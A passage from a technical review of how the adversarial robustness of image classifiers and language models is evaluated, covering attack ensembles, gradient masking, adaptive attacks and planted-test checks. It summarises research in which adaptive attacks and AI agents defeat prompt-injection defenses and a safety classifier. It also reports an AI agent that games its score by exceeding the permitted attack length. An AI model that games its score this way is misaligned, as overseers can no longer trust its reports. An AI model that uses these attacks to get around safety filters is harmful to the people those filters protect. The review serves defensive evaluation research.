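| Average accuracy left at the standard budget, relative to AutoAttack | 0.6 points lower | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |

In ℓ0, where AutoAttack has no standard version, the ensemble scored between 98.1% and 99.8%.

The largest difference was in ℓ2, where AutoAttack left one ImageNet defense with 20.3% accuracy and the ensemble left it with 15.5%. AutoAttack had therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 48 of the 1,000 images. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack was usually slightly better at the standard budget; the ensemble tied it in four cases and beat it in one. This comparison favors AutoAttack because it targets a single budget, while Scionis and colleagues chose their ensembles for the whole range of budgets.

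The largest ensemble has an advantage over AutoAttack because it always gets 12,000 queries per picture. AutoAttack skips pictures it has already broken, so it averaged between about 200 and 7,000 queries per picture, depending on the defense. In ℓ2, though, even the 4,000-query ensemble reduced accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack did on all 13 defenses, including several on which AutoAttack used over 6,000 queries.

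An evaluator who can run both attacks should do so and keep the better result for each picture. The combined accuracy can't be higher than the accuracy under either attack alone, and it is lower than both if each attack breaks some pictures that the other misses.

### How the ranking of defenses changes

At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the 12,000-query ensemble left 70.3% accuracy on a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and 58.9% on one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations. At larger budgets, the second network was more robust. Rankings commonly change with the budget. For example, all ten ImageNet defenses moved at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking as the budget varied. Some reordering is inevitable, because at very small budgets the ranking approaches the ranking by clean accuracy.

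The norm matters even more. The CIFAR-10 defense that ranked first in ℓ∞ ranked 16th of 20 in ℓ2.

A stronger attack can also reverse the ranking of two defenses at the same budget and norm. At the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, AutoAttack reduced one CIFAR-10 defense to 59.3% accuracy and another to 58.9%. The 12,000-query ensemble reduced the first to 58.6% but left the second at 58.9%. That gap of three pictures in 1,000 is far too small to show which defense is better on new pictures.

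Scionis and colleagues rank defenses without choosing a budget by comparing each one to a defense frontier. For each picture, the frontier uses the largest distance that the attack ensemble needed against any of the defenses, as if an ideal defense could always use the network most resistant on that picture. A defense's score is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier. Of the two CIFAR-10 networks compared above, the one that is 11 points behind at a budget of 0.5 scores slightly higher, 60.4% against 59.5%.

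This avoids choosing a budget by giving equal weight to all budgets up to where the frontier reaches zero. Some of those budgets may be too large to matter to a user, or large enough to change what a picture shows. The scores also depend on the attacks. When the number of queries increased from 4,000 to 12,000, one defense's ℓ0 score rose from 60.8% to 64.6%. More queries can only lower the defense's curve, but its score rose because the defense frontier fell by a larger proportion.

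Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save queries when comparing a new defense with an established one. If the new defense's curve after 4,000 queries lies below the established one's after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new defense, since more queries can only lower its curve. This comparison shows only which defense does better against the 12,000-query ensemble. The established defense could still be the less robust of the two, because its curve is also only an upper limit, and a new attack could push it below the new defense's curve.

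### From 99% of the frontier to the worst case

An attack that scores 99% can still be far from the worst case at a particular budget, even if the frontier is exact. Suppose a network classifies 100 pictures correctly, the frontier distances average 10 steps, and the largest is 40. With a score of 99%, the attack's distances exceed the frontier's by a total of 1% of 100 × (40 − 10), or 30 steps. If the attack finds changes of 8.5 steps on 30 pictures whose frontier distance is 7.5, and matches the frontier on the rest, it scores 99%, but the accuracy it measures at a budget of 8 steps is 30 points too high.

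Actual discrepancies seem much smaller. On one ImageNet defense, the 12,000-query ensemble scored 99.37% in ℓ∞. But at the standard budget of 4/255, the classifier's accuracy was 33.1% under the ensemble and 32.2% under AutoAttack, so the ensemble missed adversarial examples for at least nine of the 1,000 images.

More seriously, the frontier may be far from the true boundary distances. If every true distance were half the frontier distance, an attack that matched the frontier would still score 100%. In the earlier example with four pictures, a new attack that halved every frontier distance would cut attack A's score from 92% to 31%, with no change in A's own results. Adding attacks to a pool can only tighten the estimate, but the score doesn't show how far the estimate still is from the true distances.

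Scores from different pools are not comparable either, because a score of 99% is easier to reach if the pool is weak. AttackBench's CIFAR-10 frontier in ℓ∞ comes from 33 implementations, while Scionis and colleagues built theirs from three solvers, one of which they ran with two losses.

A large pool can still be weak if its attacks are similar, because similar attacks tend to fail on the same classifiers. Every attack in both pools uses gradients. AttackBench includes a network with Xiao and colleagues' defense, which makes gradients unreliable. AdvLib's APGD scored 95.8% on this network in ℓ∞, but that score compares it only with other gradient-based attacks. Neither pool includes the gradient-free Square Attack, which was the most effective of AutoAttack's four attacks against Xiao and colleagues' own classifier. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles do not faithfully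 evaluate such defenses.

Marro and Lombardi's comparison with an exact solver is still the best evidence that a pool can come close to the true optimum, but none of their small networks used a defense meant to hide gradients. For a large network with an unusual defense, adding one attack that works on a different principle may reveal more than adding another 20 versions of PGD. Such an attack is easy to include in the frontier, which is calculated only from the distance each attack finds for each picture.

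## Attacks designed for one defense

All the attacks in a pool can fail if they rely on the same thing and a defense removes it. Defenses most often remove the gradient.

### Gradient masking

Suppose a linear classifier computes 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 0.2 and predicts deer if the total is positive. For the input (0.5, 0.3), the total is 0.5. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can lower it by up to 0.7, which is enough to make it negative, so adversarial examples exist. The ℓ∞ distance from the input to the decision boundary is 0.5/7 ≈ 0.071.

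The defender now adds a step function that rounds each value to the nearest tenth before the classifier sees it. A small change, say to (0.51, 0.29), rounds back to (0.5, 0.3) and leaves the total at 0.5. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. A random start helps only if it lands on an adversarial example.

Adversarial examples still exist under the defense. The input (0.4, 0.4) has a total of −0.2 with or without rounding. Rounding even reduces the boundary distance from 0.071 to 0.05, because both values round to 0.4 once each has moved by slightly more than 0.05. A pool of a hundred gradient attacks could still fail to find an adversarial example.

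This is gradient masking: the defense makes the gradient useless to an attacker but does not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to replace the missing gradient with an approximation. The attack runs the real defense to get the prediction, but computes the gradient as if the step function were a smooth function that resembles it. Rounding returns roughly what it receives, so the attacker can treat it as a function that returns its input unchanged. The gradient of the total is then (3, −4), and the attack lowers the first value and raises the second. With steps of 0.04, it succeeds on the second step:

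| Step | Input | After rounding | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.30) | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.5 | deer |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.34) | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.5 | deer |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.38) | (0.4, 0.4) | −0.2 | horse |

The attack often needs more steps than usual because the approximate gradient is slightly wrong. Athalye and colleagues also found that the attack must still use the real step function to compute the prediction. Using the smooth substitute for the prediction as well made the attack many times weaker against one defense and useless against another.

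A defense can also mask gradients by making random choices. The gradient for one set of choices may be wrong for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Other defenses pass the picture through a long chain of computations, which can make the gradient vanish or explode on the way back. The attacker can then search over different variables, chosen so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the chain.

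### Nine defenses in 2018 and thirteen in 2020

An adaptive attack, as Athalye and colleagues define it, is one that the attacker constructs after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. They examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, each under the threat model that its inventors had chosen. Four of the seven show how large the differences were:

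| Defense | Dataset | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encodes each colour value as a row of ones and zeros, plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilds the picture from patches of clean pictures or by smoothing | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Resizes and pads the picture at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moves the picture toward more typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

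The paper that introduced random resizing as a defense described an attack covering more of the random choices as "computationally impossible", but averaging the gradient over random draws was enough to break the defense.

In the first row, adding the encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack from about 50% to 30% at the same budget. This happened because the encoding's inventors had trained the network on examples from an attack that the encoding weakened.

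By 2020, researchers who proposed a defense nearly always tested it with their own adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defenses from leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and still broke all of them. They told the inventors in advance, and every group acknowledged that the attacks worked except one that did not reply.

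One of the thirteen was the defense by Xiao and colleagues that had been hard to evaluate with AutoAttack. The defense keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which outputs are kept, so the scores change abruptly and the gradient is valid only in a very small region. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture at each step. This cut accuracy on an adversarially trained network from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. The network would have been more robust without the defense.

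Another of the thirteen defenses shows why pooling different kinds of attacks may not be enough. It adds noise to a picture and rejects the picture if the class scores shift suspiciously. PGD maximizes the loss, so the classifier gets its pictures wrong with unusual confidence. Minimum-norm attacks stop near the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the prediction. The test gives a high value in both cases, and the defense's inventors reported that it detected 71.4% of adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The defense then detected 17% of the altered pictures, and none after the attackers also averaged over the noise. The defense's gradients were usable, but the standard attacks optimized the wrong objective.

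The successful attacks were mostly simpler than those the defenses' inventors had tried, and they used only known techniques. The inventors had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

### Programs that adapt attacks

No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". But the lack of one attack that breaks every defense doesn't rule out a program that searches for the right attack for each defense.

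Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built such a program, Adaptive AutoAttack. It treats the usual expert adjustments as parts to combine: the attack algorithm and its settings, the loss, and changes to the network that make it easier to attack. The search has three stages:

1. The program tries removing each layer of the network, or replacing its gradient with an approximation, and keeps the version that APGD attacks most successfully. In the rounding example, this is where it could discover that treating the step function as the identity works.
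2. It tests many combinations of algorithm, settings and loss on a small sample of pictures, keeps the best quarter, doubles the sample and repeats until one attack is left.
3. It repeats the second stage on the pictures that survived, to build a sequence of attacks.

An altered picture counts only if it also fools the unmodified defense. On 10 of 24 defenses, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14, it did about as well or slightly better. Yao and colleagues describe this as partial automation, because the program can combine only parts supplied by experts.

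AI agents can write new parts of an attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break image defenses by reading the code and programming an attack. The benchmark has 51 real defense implementations from research papers and 24 tidier versions written for a course. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy under attack falls below half its clean accuracy.

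The agent had to run each defense, make it differentiable, try a one-step attack and extend that attack to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code, completed the first step for 31 of the 51 real defenses, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. Half of its 40 failures therefore came from not getting the defense to run. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in an outdated version of the TensorFlow library. These obstacles are mostly programming problems rather than attack design problems, and language models have improved fastest at programming.

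In the final version of the paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), the success rates are higher than in the first. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses, and several agents together broke 37% of these and 87% of the course versions. The models could have seen published attacks on some of the defenses during training. But in the first version, giving an agent the attack paper barely raised its success rate, so memory probably explains little of the result.

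By 2026, AI agents were improving on published attacks. The agents in *Claudini* (2026) receive a library of more than 30 attack algorithms for language models, then write new ones, test them with a fixed amount of computation and build on the results. One target was an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 harmful requests that the agents had not used in development, the best existing algorithm succeeded 47.5% of the time. Two runs with Claude Opus 4.6 produced algorithms that succeeded 75% and 80% of the time.

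The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a language model trained to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in data that the model processes. The best new algorithms succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best existing algorithm after automatic tuning. The agents had developed these algorithms on unrelated models for a different task, so the result shows that the agents had found a stronger general attack rather than one adapted to the defense.

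Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning known methods. Agents that started with a single method did much worse than those that started with the whole library. Late in one run, the agent began to game its score, for example by exceeding the permitted attack length and trying many random seeds. The measured loss fell, but the attack did no better on new cases. An evaluator who uses such agents therefore needs to test attacks on held-out cases and check that each one stays within the threat model.

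*Locks Tested Without Burglars* comes closer to testing truly adaptive attacks. In it, coding assistants such as Claude Code read the code of three defenses against prompt injection and wrote attacks for each, which raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%.

### Twelve language-model defenses

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) repeated the 2018 and 2020 exercise for language models. They tested twelve defenses against prompt injection or jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden output from a model. Most of the original evaluations had used a fixed list of known attacks, or general search methods with little computation, and reported attack success rates near zero.

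The researchers had four kinds of attack: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model proposes the variations, and attacks written by people. For each defense, they picked the kind they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. They checked all the successes by hand because automatic graders can be fooled.

| Kind of defense | Success rate of the adaptive attacks |
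|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ: 100%; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| A test that the attacker does not know | Data Sentinel: above 80%; MELON: 95% |

On one standard benchmark, a fixed list of attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against the first two defenses and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The figure for Data Sentinel measures how accurately the model carried out the attacker's task instead of the user's, and it is about the same as with no defense. The defenses were tested differently, so the table is not a ranking.

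More than 500 people also took part in an online competition to break some of the defenses. On a selected subset of scenarios, the fixed attacks never succeeded, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the participants together succeeded in all. The participants' result combines the attacks of hundreds of people, as the attack frontier combines those of different algorithms, while the 69% comes from a single search method. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how a typical participant would compare with the search.

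For image classifiers, the order is reversed. Nasr and colleagues note that simple gradient algorithms break image defenses far better than people who alter pictures by hand, and the human's job is to write the right program. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give two reasons for the difference. First, text is made of discrete pieces, so gradients are a poor guide to which change will help. Second, the attacker's aim, such as harmful output, has no exact formula that a program could maximize.

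They also point out that attacks on language models usually have no perturbation budget, since any input that produces forbidden output counts as a success, so boundary distance and the robustness curve have no obvious counterpart. The results on the twelve defenses therefore don't measure the gap between a heuristic and an exact attack on an image, but they show how much worse a fixed list of attacks can do than an attacker who adapts to the defense.

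### Why a fixed list of practical attacks cannot be the worst case

Athalye and colleagues write that a strong defense has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. The reason is that a defender who knows the list can build against it, however long the list is. For attacks that work by running the classifier and computing its gradients, this takes only four steps:

1. Let the list contain 100 attacks, each with a fixed random seed and at most 12,000 queries per picture.
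2. The defender starts with a classifier that gives the same scores to every permitted version of a test picture, with the true class on top. All its gradients there are zero.
3. The defender runs the 100 attacks on this classifier and records the images they query, at most 1.2 million per picture.
4. The defender picks one permitted image that no attack queried and makes the classifier get that image wrong.

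Every attack on the list behaves as before, because the classifier's responses to its queries have not changed. They all fail on every test picture, so the attack frontier shows 100% robust accuracy. The true figure is 0%, because every picture has an adversarial example. Each picture has up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted images, so the defender can always find one that no attack queries. If the attacks' seeds are chosen after the defender places the adversarial examples, an attack could find one, but the chance is negligible.

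An adaptive attacker who reads the code finds the hidden images immediately. Once that attack is on the list, the defender can hide the images better, and the list would then need another attack. The signature-based backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues are the extreme case, because even someone who reads all the weights cannot efficiently find an adversarial example.

The argument depends on the limit on computation. Without that limit, the list would need only one attack, an exhaustive search through all permitted images. This search is the worst case for every classifier, and no defender can design a classifier whose errors it would miss. So the conclusion covers only attacks that someone has enough computing power to run.

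Nobody is likely to build the classifier with hidden images, but a defender can get a similar result without intending to. A researcher who tries twenty designs and publishes the one that scores best against AutoAttack may have selected the one whose robustness AutoAttack overestimates most. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to test data, which give a valid result only if the researcher does not adjust the model afterward. Similarly, if the defense changes after the attack, the attacker has to start again.

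### What failed adaptive attacks are worth

An adaptive attack that fails does not prove that a classifier is robust, but it is still evidence. How much depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if the defense had a flaw. Suppose that 90% of new defenses are much weaker than their inventors report, which is not far-fetched given that Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty published defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Bayes' rule then gives the following:

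| Attacks that the defense has survived | Chance that it is still much weaker than reported |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One that exposes 10% of weak defenses | 89% |
| One that exposes 80% of weak defenses | 64% |
| Two independent ones that each expose 80% | 26% |
| Three independent ones that each expose 80% | 7% |

Independence matters as much as strength. A hundred gradient attacks that all fail on the same masked gradients count as about one.

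A failed attack is better evidence that a defense works when the attacker has tried harder. The original evaluation of Xiao and colleagues' defense ran attacks for only 20 to 40 steps. Nasr and colleagues argue that evaluators should not limit the attacker's computing power, because a defense that fails after a day of attack on a GPU cluster isn't secure in any strong sense. Extensive attacks are harder to run against language-model agents because each attempt is slow. *RATION* (2026), which presents a system that limits what AI agents may do, allowed adaptive attackers up to 200 runs per task. The paper also warns that the rival defenses it compares did not face attacks designed for them, so they may look safer than they are.

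The attacker's expertise matters. Most of the thirteen defenses examined in 2020 had withstood adaptive attacks by their own inventors before specialists broke them with known tools. An inventor knows the defense best but has a reason to stop when the attack fails. A failed attack by an outside team with a record of breaking defenses is therefore much stronger evidence of robustness than a failed attack by the inventor.

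The defender can also disclose how the defense works. Against MELON, the same kind of search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defense and 95% of the time with it. An evaluation that withheld the design would have made MELON look safer, with 24% of attacks failing instead of 5%. Recent work often assumes the attacker has this knowledge. *PIPETTE* (2026), a method for training agents against prompt injection, assumes an attacker who knows the agent's architecture, its input format and the defense. Access to the code also helps, and all thirteen groups in 2020 had released theirs or supplied it on request.

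Adversarial training has the best record on these criteria. The method was public and Athalye and colleagues tried to break it, but they could not reduce its accuracy below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed. AutoAttack later lowered the example classifier's accuracy by less than two points, whereas the adaptive attack on Xiao and colleagues' defense lowered accuracy by almost 50. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training among the few defenses that withstand adaptive attacks. However, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, scales poorly to large models and gives little protection under threat models other than the one used in training.

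## Tests of whether an evaluation has missed stronger attacks

When an attack fails on an image, either no permitted change causes an error or the attack missed one that does. Evaluators can use several checks to tell these cases apart, and an artificial example helps show what each check can detect.

Suppose a classifier withstands every change of up to 8 steps per colour value to a picture of a deer. Its trainer could add a few ReLUs that become active only when twenty particular colour values each take one secret setting out of the 17 that the budget allows. When active, these units switch the prediction to horse. Otherwise, they output zero and have zero gradient. The permitted images that trigger them form a region, the pinhole, that makes up 17⁻²⁰ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻²⁵ of all permitted images. The picture now has adversarial examples, but neither sampling nor gradients lead to them. An exact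 solver would find the pinhole if it had time to finish. Someone who read the weights might also notice the extra units, unless the trainer had hidden them cryptographically, as in an undetectable backdoor.

### More steps, restarts and optimizers

The simplest check is to give the attack more computation. If its success rate still rises, the reported accuracy was too high. The accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' classifier, for example, fell further when Square Attack was given more random starts. If the success rate levels off, a different attack may still succeed more often.

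In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) run an unusually large search of this kind. Their networks estimate the slope of surfaces, pick out chairs or locate human joints in computer-generated scenes. Between 13 and 69 numbers control each scene's layout, lighting and shapes, and the attacker may choose any values for them. The researchers run six search methods on each network, with a million queries per method. They also test each network on the worst scenes found for the other 24 networks with the same task, which brings the total to 150 million queries. They call the largest error found the "evaluation worst case" and limit their claims to it, because they cannot tell whether a search has reached the true maximum.

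During the last quarter of the search, the ratio between the worst-case errors of the best rival training method and the proposed method, Simple-PAT, changed by less than 1% on every task. This supports the comparison between the two methods but not the individual error figures, because the ratio would stay the same if both errors were still growing in proportion.

The choice of search method could matter a great deal. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search, found the worst scene for 45 of the 100 networks, more than any other method. But on the simpler chair task, it found an average error of only 0.072 for the Simple-PAT networks. Random sampling found 0.383, and TuRBO, a search guided by a statistical model of earlier results, found 1.71. CMA-ES probably did so badly because Simple-PAT trains its networks against a version of it.

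Even six search methods together can miss stronger attacks. In a prototype of the same task, changing an object's position or size also changed its colour in a seemingly random way, so the error at one setting did little to help the searches find a larger error nearby. The six searches found an average worst-case error of 1.13 for the Simple-PAT networks, but scenes borrowed from other networks raised it to 3.11. In a revised version whose scenes varied more smoothly, the searches found 1.77 and borrowed scenes raised it to 2.16. Testing a classifier on adversarial examples found for other classifiers can therefore reveal missed attacks, and it takes little extra computation.

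Nugent and Deng prove that, under mild continuity conditions, a search that eventually covers the whole space approaches the true worst case. They also prove that the largest error found can still jump after any given number of queries, since a failure region may lie in a part of the space the search has not yet covered. The pinhole is such a region, and 150 million random queries would have about a 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ chance of hitting it, so the success rate would look flat.

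### Planted adversarial examples

Another way to test an attack is to give it a problem with a known answer. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, alter the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, and then check whether the attack finds one. For each test picture, the procedure is:

1. Keep every layer of the network except the last.
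2. Sample random points well inside the perturbation budget and at least one point exactly at its edge.
3. Train a new last layer that gives the original picture and the inner points one label and the edge points another. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the picture.
4. Run the original attack on this two-class network.

Every edge point is now an adversarial example within the budget. The test score is the share of pictures on which the attack finds an adversarial example, and an attack needs at least 0.95 to pass. Zimmermann and colleagues also measure how often random sampling succeeds with about as many queries, to check that the problem is not too easy.

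For defenses with a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, the researchers plant only examples that the detector accepts. They then run an inverted test, in which the attack must find examples that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one test by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

When the method was applied to thirteen published defenses, the original evaluations of eleven failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of these eleven. For one of the remaining two, the original attack scored only 0.04 because a programming error left some of the network's internal statistics changing during the attack. Fixing the error and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 1.0 and cut the defense's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. For the other, the original attack ignored the defense's detector and scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two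 tests. An attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. One used a working attack but gave it the classifier's prediction instead of the true label, so the attack sometimes changed a wrong classification to the right one. The test cannot reveal this error because the altered network always classifies the original picture correctly. In the other, the planted problem was too easy, since random sampling solved it more than 75% of the time.

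Passing the test is therefore only moderate evidence that an evaluation is sound. Suppose that 90% of new evaluations are badly flawed, that the test catches 11 in 13 of these, and that every sound evaluation passes. An evaluation that passes then still has a 58% chance of being badly flawed.

Moving the new decision boundary closer to the planted points makes the test harder because it leaves less room for adversarial examples. On one defense, this lowered the scores of two weaker attacks, which had left the original network with 32.32% and 8.16% accuracy, while a version of FAB that had left it with 0.71% kept a perfect score. If the test is too hard, an attack that would have been strong enough for the real defense can fail it. Four of the attacks that broke the thirteen defenses also failed the test.

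This test also fails in the pinhole case. The new last layer creates adversarial examples that an attack can find by following ordinary gradients, and an attack that finds all of them may still have no way to find the pinhole.

### Signs of a broken search

Attacks often leave traces of what went wrong. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, define six warning signs for gradient attacks, each with a remedy:

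| Warning sign | How the program detects it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Replace the gradient of the layer responsible with an approximation |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average over 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | Average the gradient over random changes |
| Silent success | The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a picture that is not one | Return the best picture found |
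| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The altered picture fools a simplified copy of the defense but not the defense itself | Attack the complete defense |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

The silent-success error, in which an attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later input that fails, affected PGD in the four most popular Python libraries for adversarial attacks. The unconstrained test removes the limit on how much the attack can change an image. The attack can then turn a picture of a deer into any other picture, including one that the classifier labels a horse, so if it still fails, it must have become stuck.

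Pintor and colleagues re-examined seven defenses with flawed evaluations, using 100 images for each. Every original evaluation showed at least one warning sign. The defenses' accuracy under attack was between 32% and 95% in those evaluations, and fell to between 0% and 9% after the researchers applied the remedies. No warning signs appeared when they ran PGD on an undefended network and on an adversarially trained one.

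One of the seven defenses shows why an attack's convergence is not enough. APGD with the DLR loss left 68% accuracy and showed no sign of incomplete optimization. But it failed on seven of ten pictures with an unlimited budget, and a repaired PGD attack reduced accuracy to 1%. Against Xiao and colleagues' defense, the repaired attack reduced accuracy to 9%, and two warning signs remained. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of a network with this defense to nearly zero, using ten times as many random copies per step.

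Warning signs can also be hard to interpret. On six other robust classifiers, including several from RobustBench, APGD failed on two to ten of the ten pictures even with an unlimited perturbation budget. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. The failures prove that the attack can get stuck, but not that it missed an adversarial example within the usual budget of 8/255. Liu and colleagues' ensembles later barely lowered AutoAttack's figures for the leading CIFAR-10 defenses, so any errors at that budget may have been small.

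RobustBench uses a simpler test, which flags an evaluation if Square Attack leaves the classifier with lower accuracy than the gradient attacks do. This test would have flagged Xiao and colleagues' classifier, because Square Attack made it misclassify more images than any gradient attack did.

None of these signs would reveal the pinhole. The classifier has useful gradients and a stable loss, and the attack can converge normally and succeed once the budget is large enough. Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may exist even if no indicator is triggered.

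### Mislabeled training examples

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* plants test cases before training. The auditor picks 500 canaries, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, that seem close to a decision boundary, and relabels each as its most likely wrong class without changing its pixels. After training, the auditor selects the canaries for which the network predicts the false label and runs PGD to see whether a change within the budget makes the network predict the true label.

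With Mądry and colleagues' training method, the network learned the false label for 67.40% of the canaries, or 337 pictures. PGD restored the true label for 91.10% of these, or 307. An ordinary attack on the same network succeeded on only 36.82% of correctly classified test pictures, but the two rates concern different kinds of input:

| | Canary recovery | Ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Training pictures near a boundary, deliberately mislabeled | Correctly classified test pictures |
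| Prediction before the attack | The false label learned in training | The true label |
| Goal of the attack | The true label | A wrong label |
| Success rate at 8/255 | 91.10% | 36.82% |

The paper concludes that standard evaluations largely miss the failures that canaries expose, but this gap does not show that the ordinary attack missed adversarial examples on the test pictures. A network trained on thousands of correctly labeled deer is likely to call most pictures near a mislabeled deer "deer", so we should expect PGD to easily find one of them.

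A control experiment supports this explanation. When the auditors chose both the pictures and the false labels at random, the network learned the false label for only 3% of the pictures, or about 15. PGD still restored the true label for 80% of those. The sample is small, but the result suggests that mislabeling alone accounts for much of the high recovery rate.

The audit can be more decisive for certified defenses, because a change that restores the true label within a canary's certified radius would prove the certificate wrong. The auditors found no such case, although the average certified ℓ2 radius under randomized smoothing was 0.061 for canaries, compared with 0.449 for ordinary pictures.

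The audit also requires training a new network with the canaries in its data. If someone had added the pinhole to the original network, the audit would not examine that network.

### Estimating the steepest slope

Extreme value theory is the study of how the largest values in random samples behave. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use it to estimate a lower limit on the boundary distance without running an attack. Let g(x) be the true class's lead over another class, and let L be the largest dual norm of the gradient of g within a radius R of the picture. Within that radius, the lead can't shrink faster than L per unit of change, so

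d(x) ≥ min(g(x)/L, R), for errors into that class

For the linear classifier with weights (3, −4) and a margin of 2, the gradient is the same everywhere and has an ℓ2 norm of 5. The formula gives 2/5 = 0.4, the exact distance. In a neural network, the gradient varies with the input, and computing its maximum norm is infeasible for large networks.

Weng and colleagues' score, CLEVER, replaces L with an estimate. The program measures the gradient at 1,024 random points, keeps the largest norm, and repeats this 500 times. As the sample size grows, the distribution of such maxima, suitably rescaled, can approach only three families of distributions. The program fits one of these, the reverse Weibull, to the 500 maxima. This family has a finite upper end, which the program uses as its estimate of L.

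The scores were not always valid lower bounds. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the ℓ2 score exceeded the size of an adversarial change found by an attack for up to 25% of images, compared with at most 4% for two other ImageNet networks. Scores can also be too low to be informative. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average ℓ∞ score was 0.002, while the better of two attacks needed an average change of 0.018. Weng and colleagues suggest that a large gap may point to an undiscovered stronger attack. It may also mean only that the slope is steepest at a point that no path to the decision boundary passes through, or in a direction that no such path follows.

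Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample uses a staircase function to round each input value before it reaches a vulnerable network. The gradient is then zero at practically every sampled point, so CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. CLEVER's theory does not cover functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which the theory does cover, and makes the ramps so narrow that the samples almost never land on one. Rounding inside a computer can accidentally have the same effect, and CLEVER gives the user no warning.

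Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that an evaluator with full access to the network can compute the gradient as if the staircase were not there. When they tested this on an ImageNet network, reducing the colour depth of the pictures lowered the average score against the most likely wrong class from 0.142 to 0.102, so the masking no longer made the network look more robust. This answers the staircase example only if the evaluator knows which component to bypass, and the score is still an estimate, not a bound. The 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* still lists CLEVER among methods for estimating how steeply a network's output can change.

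CLEVER misses the pinhole even though the gradients are not masked. None of the gradients it samples comes from the steep wall around the pinhole, so the score is the same as if the pinhole did not exist.

### Estimating rare failures

An evaluator can also estimate what share of the permitted changes causes an error, but plain sampling is too slow if this share is small. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a probability of about 10⁻ʳ to within 10% takes 10ʳ⁺² samples. For the pinhole, that would be about 4 × 10²⁶ samples.

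Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use a faster method called multi-level splitting. It divides one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones:

1. Draw, say, 1,000 random permitted changes and compute how far the true class leads after each.
2. Keep the 100 with the smallest lead, and take the largest lead among them as the new limit.
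3. Copy these 100 until there are 1,000 again. Move each copy randomly many times, rejecting any move that takes the lead above the limit.
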